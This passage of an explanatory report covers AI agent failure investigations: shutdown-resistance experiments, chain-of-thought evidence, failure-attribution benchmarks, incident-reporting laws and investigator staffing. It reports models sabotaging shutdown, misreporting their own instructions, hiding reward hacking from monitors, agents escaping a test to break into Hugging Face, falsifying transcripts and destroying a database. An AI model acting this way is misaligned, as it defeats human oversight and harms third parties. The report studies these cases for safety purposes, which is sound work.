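| The original instructions, with the shutdown only after the problems are finished | 100% |

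The team also tried the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, 500 times each, and both models always complied. The team concluded that confusion about priorities explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did.

Google DeepMind's 7% covers only the runs in which Gemini complied immediately. It counted anything else as a failure, including an attempt to save its answers first, so Gemini did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, and by that measure Gemini had never resisted when instructed to allow the shutdown. The two organisations' percentages are therefore not comparable.

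The step from 84% to 100% also involved two changes. The new instructions gave the shutdown priority and explained that complying meant asking for the next problem as usual. The team had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing because it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown. Either change might account for most of the improvement, and testing a version with only one of them would have shown which.

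A small outside test reproduced the basic result. In *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week BlueDot project, a participant ran Palisade's code on o4-mini and found resistance in about 15% of 100 runs. Resistance fell to zero with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's. Zero in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 runs with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

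Palisade later tested 13 models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. Adding that instruction cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when told that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Thorstad, a philosopher, considers this weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, since most of the problem lay with one model doing one harmless task.

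The experiments provide less evidence about motive. A critic commenting on Google DeepMind's post suggested that a model may well recognise that staying on helps it finish its work, but care more about explicit instructions. If so, clear instructions hide the worrying reasoning without removing it. A member of the team answered that wanting to finish the current task is different from a general wish to survive, and that the first is enough to explain the results. Both explanations predict full compliance when the instructions are clear, so the 100% figures don't show which is right.

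Tests that raised the stakes of shutdown gave different results. When Palisade added a warning that the model would never run again, resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. Google DeepMind's threat of replacement had no effect, but the team added it only after telling the model that shutdown took priority. The threat may matter only when the instructions leave that priority unclear, or the models may have treated Palisade's dramatic warning as a cue to play a part. A fairer test would compare clear and unclear instructions, each with and without the threat, and score all four versions the same way.

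Google DeepMind's main claim is that the wording affects the result too strongly for anyone to measure a mild preference for survival in this environment. That claim is well supported, and it applies to Palisade's evidence for self-preservation as much as to anyone's evidence against it. Google DeepMind doesn't rule out such a preference, and it accepts that resistance might return in a modified test.

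### Reasoning text as evidence of motive

Google DeepMind based its explanation on Gemini's chain of thought, which mentioned finishing the task or protecting its progress whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning. The team predicted that clearer priorities would fix this and tested the prediction. Reasoning text is probably most useful as a source of explanations to test.

The same text also supported another explanation. In 89% of those failures, it included speculation by Gemini about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. A model that treats the task as a game might disable a script that it would leave alone elsewhere.

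Palisade had less evidence because OpenAI doesn't show users its models' raw reasoning, so Palisade asked the models afterwards what they had done. Many admitted the sabotage and said they needed to complete the task, but one reported that it had "followed the developer instructions to override shutdown", when its instructions had been the opposite. Schlatter and colleagues treat such explanations as unreliable, and the Replit agent's claim that it panicked deserves the same caution.

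Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because the model uses that text when choosing the action. But the reasoning can leave things out, and training can make this worse. Ezell and colleagues point to 2025 research by Baker and others on models that cheated on tests. In one case, an OpenAI agent's reasoning plainly showed its plan to skip the checks on its code. When researchers penalised models for writing such thoughts, however, the models could learn to hide the cheating instead of stopping it. An investigator who finds nothing suspicious in an agent's reasoning therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model to avoid writing suspicious thoughts.

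A written intention to deceive is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one. Reasoning text is also better evidence of what an agent had noticed than of why it acted. In the Hugging Face attack, it showed that some agents knew they were exceeding their task, but not which search they would have given up more readily, the one for the solutions or the one for information about the grader.

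Investigators can test whether a stated reason influenced an agent's action by removing it. They cut the sentence that gives the reason, let the model continue from that point many times, and count how often it still takes the action. If the rate barely changes, the model may have been likely to take the action anyway. The reason may also have been stated earlier, in which case they would need to cut every version of it.

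### Looking for causes in training

Rerunning an agent can show which situations trigger a failure, but not how the model came to react that way. The cause may be in its training. Investigators have three main ways to look for it there, all of which depend on the developer's cooperation.

The most practical test is to have a language model search the training records for similar behaviour, as OpenAI did when it found tasks that had rewarded rule-breaking. But Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $300 per transcript on close reading. At that rate, a million training runs would cost $300 million, so a company has to start with a cheap filter, as Anthropic did in its search for incidents.

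Searching for rare behaviour also produces many false alarms. Suppose 500 runs in a million contain the behaviour, and the search catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 400 real cases and almost 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged runs contain the behaviour. Someone has to check the flagged runs before counting them. The investigator should then compare the scores of runs with and without the behaviour, since training strengthens an action only if it tends to score better than the alternatives.

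An ablation, which means retraining the model without the suspect tasks, can test whether those tasks taught it to misbehave. This is a more direct test than looking for a link between the behaviour and high scores, because even a clear link doesn't prove that the model learned the behaviour from the high-scoring attempts. The developer should also train a version without an equal number of randomly chosen tasks, because removing any data can change a model. With three suspect groups, the developer would train five versions, including the random removal and one with all the original data. Training each version three times takes 15 runs.

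Doing 15 full training runs of a leading model is not feasible. A developer can save most of the cost by restarting from a copy saved just before the suspect stage, or by using a smaller model, though a small model may never show the behaviour. An ablation can also miss a real cause. If two groups of tasks each produce the same unwanted behaviour, removing only one group may change nothing.

The third approach traces an action back to individual training examples without retraining. It estimates how much the probability of the action would change if one example had been missing:

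change in log P(action) ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *e*

Here *n* is the number of training examples. Moving the model's weights in direction *g* makes the action more likely, and moving them in direction *e* makes the model do worse on the example. *H* describes how sharply the overall training error curves around the current weights. The result is negative if the example pushed the model towards the action, because removing the example would make the action less likely.

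This requires the weights, the training data and a separate calculation for each suspect example. For a large model, *H* is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has converged and that one example makes only a small difference. Neither assumption fits reinforcement learning well, where an early success changes which runs the model produces next. The estimates are most useful for choosing which data to remove in an ablation.

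### Automated diagnosis of agent failures

Few companies can afford to have people read every failed run, so researchers are trying to get AI models to find the mistake. Some methods assign each failure to a category. MAST, for example, sorts 14 types of failure into three groups: poor specification of the task or system, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking. Six expert annotators helped develop it over repeated rounds of refining the categories, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, which is close to perfect. People who haven't spent weeks discussing the definitions would probably agree less.

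*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a newer taxonomy of failures, for agents that debate an answer. Annotators' sets of labels overlapped by 82% for broad categories and 73% for detailed ones. An automatic labeller scored 0.91 and 0.84 out of 1 against the labels people finally agreed on. The study finds that the main problem is often the agents' failure to correct the first mistake after seeing better evidence, rather than the mistake itself.

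Other methods try to identify the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step, usually defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one failed run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. The decisive step was step 16, when another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in that table. As a result, the answer at step 19 was five films instead of six.

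That run comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failures. When it appeared, the best methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Tests in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) show that results have since improved a great deal, but long runs remain difficult.

| Benchmark and method | Average steps per run | Right agent or role | Exact step |
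|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 22 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, DeFA | 22 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs, DeFA | 7.5 (whole benchmark) | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, best method | 156 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

DeFA works out which steps used information from which earlier ones, then follows the error back to the step that introduced it. But part of the improvement since 2025 comes from newer models. One of the original methods repeatedly halves the transcript to find the mistake. When Deng and colleagues ran it with a 2026 model, it identified the exact step 37.5% of the time. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no consistent gain in step accuracy with model size or capability.

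Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 failures in which the original mistake typically came 48 steps before the end. In one, a travel agent mistook nightly prices for the cost of a two-night stay, and later checks corrected a different sum but not the wrong price. The best method identified the responsible role in 51.1% of cases, only a modest improvement on the 40.3% it would score by always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task.

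The human answers used to compute these scores are also unreliable. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators examined the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. The paper argues that benchmarks with a single correct answer make models look worse than they are, and that models asked several times produce much the same range of explanations as the experts. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that AI judges also disagree with each other, even when given identical information.

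An explanation can fall within the experts' range of opinion and still miss the cause. *Who&When Pro* avoids this problem by creating failures with a known cause. It replays the start of a successful run exactly, inserts one error and lets the run fail, a method that produced 12,326 examples. Models find these errors much more easily, but the runs are short, and an inserted error may stand out more than a natural one. Even on these examples, DeFA identified the type of error only 41% of the time.

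Many logs keep only each agent's output, and it would help to record the input too. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% in attribution when a method has both.

Feeding DeFA's diagnoses into a system that improves agents' skills raised accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points. But DeFA judges whether correcting a step would have saved the run by reasoning about the transcript, without rerunning the agent with the step corrected. An investigator can use such a diagnosis to decide where to start rerunning. On LongRCA Bench, the best method came within five steps of the agreed answer 37.4% of the time. Testing each of the 11 steps in that range 50 times would take 550 reruns, and in most cases the decisive step would lie outside that range.

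## Reporting laws and the evidence they produce

An investigator can rerun a failed agent only if the company kept the records and agrees to share them. Reporting laws could require companies to keep and share these records, but the laws in force in December 2026 only require a few large developers to notify officials after very serious harm. Outside researchers rarely see the notices.

### What each law requires

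The European Union's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The supplier must report any "serious incident", meaning one in which the system directly or indirectly led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that near misses don't count. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents too, along with possible remedies.

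California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the ones that take the most computing power to train.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | In force in December 2026 | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National regulators | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Due from August 2026, but the high-risk rules it depends on face delay | No routine publication |
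| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Yes | No routine publication |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yes | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | State agencies | 72 hours | No, both start in 2027 | Nothing yet |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk, to December 2027 or later. This delays Article 73 indirectly, because a company can hardly report a failure in a high-risk system before it has to determine whether its system is high-risk. Article 73 has therefore probably produced few reports.

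The reporting requirement most useful to researchers is in the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies Article 55. Companies that sign it agree to include a root-cause analysis in their reports, describing the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The Code also sets deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use.

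California's law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

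Only the fourth kind can occur before anyone is harmed. New York adopted the same definition. An earlier version of its bill had tied reportable incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said that the incident fell below their reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The agents had injured nobody, so only the law's fourth category, which covers deception, could have applied. The agents had falsified some transcripts, but it would be hard to argue that this showed a higher risk of catastrophe, and the falsification became public only more than a month after the intrusion. The deception category therefore depends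 on facts that may emerge only from a long investigation, which the law doesn't require.

OpenAI notified the EU. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to, because the intrusion doesn't obviously fit any of the Act's four kinds of harm. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. However, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was still planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

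Neither regime required an outside investigation, and GovAI notes that the EU doesn't make developers routinely share their lessons with the rest of the industry.

OpenAI filed another report with the Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Commission confirmed the filing but would not say when it had arrived or which article it fell under, so outsiders can't check whether it was on time. Hennis suggests that companies may report doubtful cases partly because, under the Code of Practice, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which gives companies a reason to report when in doubt.

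Companies were slow to disclose incidents when no deadline clearly applied. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only did so after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

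Short deadlines wouldn't fix every delay. Anthropic's model sent its false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic would probably have met a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery, as California's does. Most of the delay occurred because Anthropic didn't notice the tip. A company that monitors its agents poorly also detects fewer incidents, so it has fewer to report.

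### Washington's steps in October 2026

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an agent has broken out of a test. On 9 October, the White House tried to fill this gap with an announcement. Anthropic had just disclosed that its agents had sent forms, including visa applications, to government websites. In response, the Super Intelligence Force, a Trump administration task force on AI, said that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the announcement.

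The task force called this a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force also has no statutory authority, as *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) had pointed out days earlier. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it put the Pentagon official Emil Michael in charge of designing a reporting process. Michael has since vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Companies therefore have good reason to report something, but the demand is backed by one administration's displeasure and may not last beyond that administration.

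The day after the meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA (intelligence) and CISA (civilian cybersecurity) published a more careful document. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set. The incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. The Hugging Face intrusion and the visa applications both qualify. The definition excludes cases where an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions, because someone did instruct the agent.

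The document defines near misses separately, as events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It asks companies to arrange for independent outside auditors and evaluators. According to Hoefer, it also asks them to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, analyse root causes and write after-action reports. A company that did all this would have much of what Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have. But the practices are voluntary, and the reports would go to the three agencies. Publishing them would be a separate step.

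A binding federal duty to report could take years to take effect. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyberattacks within 72 hours (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). In November 2026 the rule to implement it was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

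### AI incidents in company filings

Companies listed on American stock exchanges already have to tell investors about events that matter to their finances. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how many AI incidents reach the public this way. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 to 21 listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

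| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. In 84 of the 278 cases it covered both the technology and the type of harm involved, and in the other 194 it covered only one of the two.

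Companies seem to have disclosed incidents in the filings because of their financial or legal consequences. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment connected with Cruise. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors appeared in the filings, nor did any of their legal consequences.

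The low count of disclosures is fairly reliable. Chincholikar and Chawla checked their search by reading every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed, and they found no disclosures. The search could still have missed disclosures for up to about 7% of such incidents. Even then, it would have missed only about 20, and fewer than one incident in ten would have appeared in the filings. The category for legal consequences is less reliable, because a second coder disagreed with all three classifications.

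The study doesn't show that anyone broke the law. Companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's error may cost Alphabet too little for an investor to notice. The sample also excludes private companies, including Anthropic, although it filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Securities law was never meant to record accidents, and it evidently doesn't produce such a record as a side effect.

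### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief on 18 September 2026, before the White House acted. It argues that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, hacked companies and developers' own disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends seven changes:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
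2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports, to encourage early and candid reports.
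7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which reported the intrusion to the police before it knew that the agents responsible were OpenAI's. The second would achieve little without a lower threshold of harm. California's reporting form already covers internal use, but the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the law because nobody was hurt.

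The fifth is probably the cheapest and would help most of the investigators described so far. A rule that covered only logs would still let a company withhold the model, as OpenAI did, so a better rule would make the developer keep a secured copy of the model that approved investigators could use.

An independent investigation is the most expensive item on the list and the one companies have most reason to resist. It is also the only one that would have let outsiders question OpenAI's own decisions. An accident board could do the work, and so could approved private investigators if the company could not choose the questions.

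### Near misses, safe harbours and the lesson from aviation

One crash greatly strengthened the case for reporting near misses. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the incident.

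The next year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the confidential reporting scheme that NASA now runs. NASA took over because pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the FAA waives penalties for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers have since sent in more than two million reports, and anyone can search a database of the anonymised ones.

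The scheme is good evidence that people will describe their mistakes to a body that can't punish them. But it is weaker evidence for the safe harbours that GovAI wants to try, because it protects individuals. A pilot who reports a confusing instruction doesn't shield the airline from a lawsuit. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a scheme that let an engineer at OpenAI report, without fear of losing their job, that a test had continued after an alert.

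Aviation has also tried leniency for companies, with mixed results. Under a separate FAA programme, airlines can avoid fines by disclosing their own violations and correcting them. In 2007 Southwest Airlines used it to disclose that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft, and an FAA supervisor let the planes keep flying uninspected. The FAA later proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest paid $7.5 million. The airline had reported candidly, as the programme intended, but the regulator had become too accommodating to insist that it correct the problem.

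Hoefer observes that a frank report can be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. A safe harbour could remove companies' fear of liability at the victims' expense. A narrower version seems more defensible. Courts could not use the report itself as evidence, but they would still have access to the underlying logs, and the company would lose the protection if it reported late or failed to make the repair. Federal law already treats the NTSB's accident reports in roughly this way. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a kind of bond as another incentive. Developers would pay in money at the start and gradually get it back as long as they took part in good faith.

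The main practical objection to near-miss reporting is that it could produce too many reports to review. After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. If one in 100,000 contained a near miss, that one company would file about 4,800 reports, several times the number of new domestic cases the NTSB handles in a year. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the volume of alerts already burdens the people who monitor AI systems. NASA handles the volume of its reports by having analysts screen them all and examine only some in full. An AI scheme could ask for individual reports of the most serious near misses and regular summaries of the rest.

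*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommended combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, as aviation does. Airlines must report accidents, while pilots may report near misses. The EU has a partial version of this system. The AI Act doesn't mention near misses, but Hennis found them in three places in the Code of Practice. A developer must take them into account, and may have to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model as a result, but it doesn't have to report the near misses themselves.

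### Reporting beyond the frontier developers

New York's law would not have covered the Air Canada chatbot or Replit's decision to give an agent access to live data, since neither company is a frontier developer. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, written for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that limiting the law to frontier developers leaves out much of the danger. They cite a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto, where researchers showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

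Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to depend on how much an agent can do unsupervised, which tools it has and where it works, rather than on the computing power used to train the model. They also want reports from the whole supply chain. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, its developer can't see what goes wrong, so a law that covers only developers won't produce a report.

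Their criteria fit the causes of past failures better than computing power does. Replit's agent could destroy the database because of the access it had, regardless of how much computing power was used to train its model. But a small business that runs an agent has no staff to analyse root causes and may not notice an incident. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier, along with shared standards for reporting and analysing incidents. A short form that automatically attached the model version, permissions and recent logs would probably yield better evidence from such a business than a legal duty to explain the cause.

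They also warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that there is no reliable way to minimise this. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI make the concern credible.

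## Who investigates AI failures and who pays for it

If reporting laws ever produce detailed accounts of AI failures, few people will be available to study them. Daniel Atherton, the lead editor of the AI Incident Database, has contributed 902 of its incidents, according to the database's *About* page. No other named contributor has added more than 93. Atherton has a doctorate in English and also teaches at Georgetown University.

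The table lists the main organisations that work publicly on incidents. Most also do other work, and few publish what they spend on incidents.

| Organisation | Work on incidents | Published staff | Published money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Collaborative | Runs the AI Incident Database | Executive director and lead editor, with outside engineers | Grants of $550,000 and $100,000 |
| AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor | Collect incidents | No separate figure | No separate figure |
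| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Labels the AI Incident Database's records | Core team of six, for all its work | No separate figure |
| CSET and GovAI | Propose reporting rules | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| METR | Investigates inside AI companies | 35, for all its work | About $71 million in commitments over six months, for all its work |
| Redwood Research | Took part in the Hugging Face inquiry | No separate figure | No separate figure |
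| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and examined its own failed test | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Teams inside AI companies | Investigate their employers' incidents | No separate figure | No separate figure |

### Collectors and policy researchers

The Responsible AI Collaborative is small, but official records make it look smaller. Cause IQ's summary of its tax filings shows no employees, revenue or expenses for 2023. According to the grants directory Granted AI, this is because another charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund, reports all the Collaborative's expenses. The Waking Up Foundation gave the Collaborative $550,000 in 2022, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $100,000. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, also provides substantial support, and the database's website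 lists four of the institute's engineers.

The database's popularity has made it more expensive to run. McGregor (2026) reported in *Funding the AIID* that users transferred enough data in November 2025 to download the whole collection nearly 80,000 times. The next month, traffic exceeded what the servers could handle for free. McGregor wondered whether AI agents accounted for some of the traffic.

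MIT's incident tracker would have nothing new to label if the database ran out of money. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the company Arcola AI provides the tracker's software. Its *Team* page lists the core team, along with undergraduates and fellows from MARS, a mentored research programme.

CSET and GovAI mostly write policy. In 2024 CSET found no concerted American effort to monitor and document AI incidents. GovAI also runs training programmes, and it reports that their alumni went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. A newer body, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), is a think tank that works out how outsiders should audit AI developers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says it aims to make such audits "effective and universal".

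Several of these organisations have people in common. Heather Frase co-wrote CSET's recommendations on incident reporting, sits on the AI Incident Database's board and belongs to the OECD's network of AI experts. McGregor runs the database and was AVERI's founding lead research engineer. This overlap probably helps the organisations work together, but when several of them endorse the same definition or reporting form, they may not have done so independently.

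### METR's money and its rules

METR is by far the best funded of the outside investigators whose finances are public. In August 2026, it announced on its *Updates* page about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. The money will pay for studies of what AI agents can do, assessments of companies' risks, tests of monitoring systems and investigations of incidents, among other things. The announcement's summary doesn't include a breakdown.

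For comparison, METR received about $17 million from a joint award in 2024, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The new commitments equal almost half of the NTSB's budget request for one year, while METR has less than a tenth of the NTSB's staff. But donors may spread their payments over several years.

METR says its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This is stricter than its earlier policy. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She gave this, along with the free use of models that companies provide,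 as an example of METR's conflicting incentives.

METR still accepts that free use. The Hugging Face inquiry used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which METR could now buy with less than 1% of its new commitments. But it can't buy unreleased models or private transcripts, so its dependence on access is more serious than its dependence on credits. Regulation could reduce both kinds of dependence. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of the riskiest models are already expected to give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026).

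METR's funding rule doesn't cover governments. METR has a small contract with the European AI Office, and the UK AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders. METR would therefore be reviewing a funder in the planned outside review of the institute's failed July test. METR promises on its website to disclose any conflicts it can't remove when it assesses companies, and the same disclosure would make sense here.

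Holding companies' secrets also makes an investigator a target. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A smaller group wanting to do similar work would have to pay for comparable security before any company trusted it with transcripts.

Teams inside AI companies don't have this access problem, but their employers control what they publish. McGregor recommends that companies have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability, and is working with the non-profit Arcadia Impact on how to do this. This might get more incidents recorded and fixed, but it could also make the records harder for outsiders to obtain, since involving lawyers often lets a company keep documents confidential.

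### Hiring at up to $503,000

Barnes told Business Insider in July 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed but was held back by a shortage of suitable people. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported on the interview in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Barnes would ideally like METR to be many times larger. A colleague, Neev Parikh, said the shortage already limited which questions METR could study, and that he would be happy to see the whole field grow tenfold. Barnes's claim is more believable because a charity funded by donations has little reason to play down its need for money.

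Salaries support this too. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* lists a salary of $286,000 to $503,000 a year, compared with $158,000 to $365,000 for its research scientists in 2024. The bottom of the newer range is about 80% higher, though the comparison is rough because the jobs differ. If all 35 staff earned the midpoint of the newer range, salaries would cost about $14 million a year, and the $71 million would cover them for about five years.

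Chris Painter, METR's president, said its salaries are close to what AI companies pay, but it can't offer shares. For someone at a company about to go public, the shares may be worth much more than the salary. METR also wants technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, which rules out some otherwise qualified people. Painter expects that clear regulation would persuade more AI company employees to join.

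New laws could worsen the shortage before they relieve it. Several American bills would require AI developers to undergo checks against safety standards by private bodies called independent verification organisations. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that a Massachusetts bill would require a yearly audit of each company's compliance and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved.

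Suppose the bill covered ten developers, requiring thirty evaluations a year, and each evaluation took five people two months. That would take 300 person-months a year, or 25 people working full time, not counting the yearly audits. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, excluding its leaders. Incident investigations would need the same people, and an auditor with a legal deadline can't easily interrupt that work to spend six days at OpenAI.

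Organisations also recruit from one another, which doesn't add people to the field. Ryan Greenblatt took part in the Hugging Face inquiry as Redwood Research's chief scientist, and METR's website now lists him among its technical staff.

### Routes into the work

People reach incident analysis from several professions, and each tends to prepare them for a different part of it.

Security responders know how to preserve evidence and work out what an intruder did. They were the first to notice both the Hugging Face intrusion and the British institute's runaway test. Reliability engineers, who keep large services running, are better prepared for failures like Anthropic's three overlapping bugs, which were in the software around the model, not the model itself. Neither job usually involves asking what a model learned in training, but machine-learning researchers can investigate that. METR told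 its donors in mid-2026 that it had hired people from top PhD programmes and given permanent jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors.

Simon Mylius, who leads MIT's incident tracker, came from safety engineering. He spent 13 years working on safety-critical systems for hydrogen and high-voltage vehicles, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile, *Simon Mylius*. In it, he says incident investigation is a mature method in hazardous industries but is largely absent from frontier AI development. According to his OECD profile, also titled *Simon Mylius*, he took a GovAI fellowship in early 2025 to apply Leveson's methods to frontier AI, then moved on to the tracker, and he belongs to the OECD's expert group on incidents.

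Social scientists and people trained in the humanities have mostly worked on the databases. Editors have to decide whether two newspaper stories describe the same event and how much of an allegation to repeat, and a background in English or journalism is at least as useful for these decisions as one in programming. Social scientists could also do more of the work in investigations, since interviewing staff about why a test continued after an alert is much closer to their training than to that of most machine-learning researchers.

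Advertised jobs reflect some of these needs. METR's advertisement is mainly for someone to test models, but it asks for skills that incident investigators use:

- working out how an unfamiliar system behaves and debugging it from its logs
- reading transcripts closely enough to spot errors in them
- writing up results for regulators, companies and the public
- dealing with contacts at AI companies

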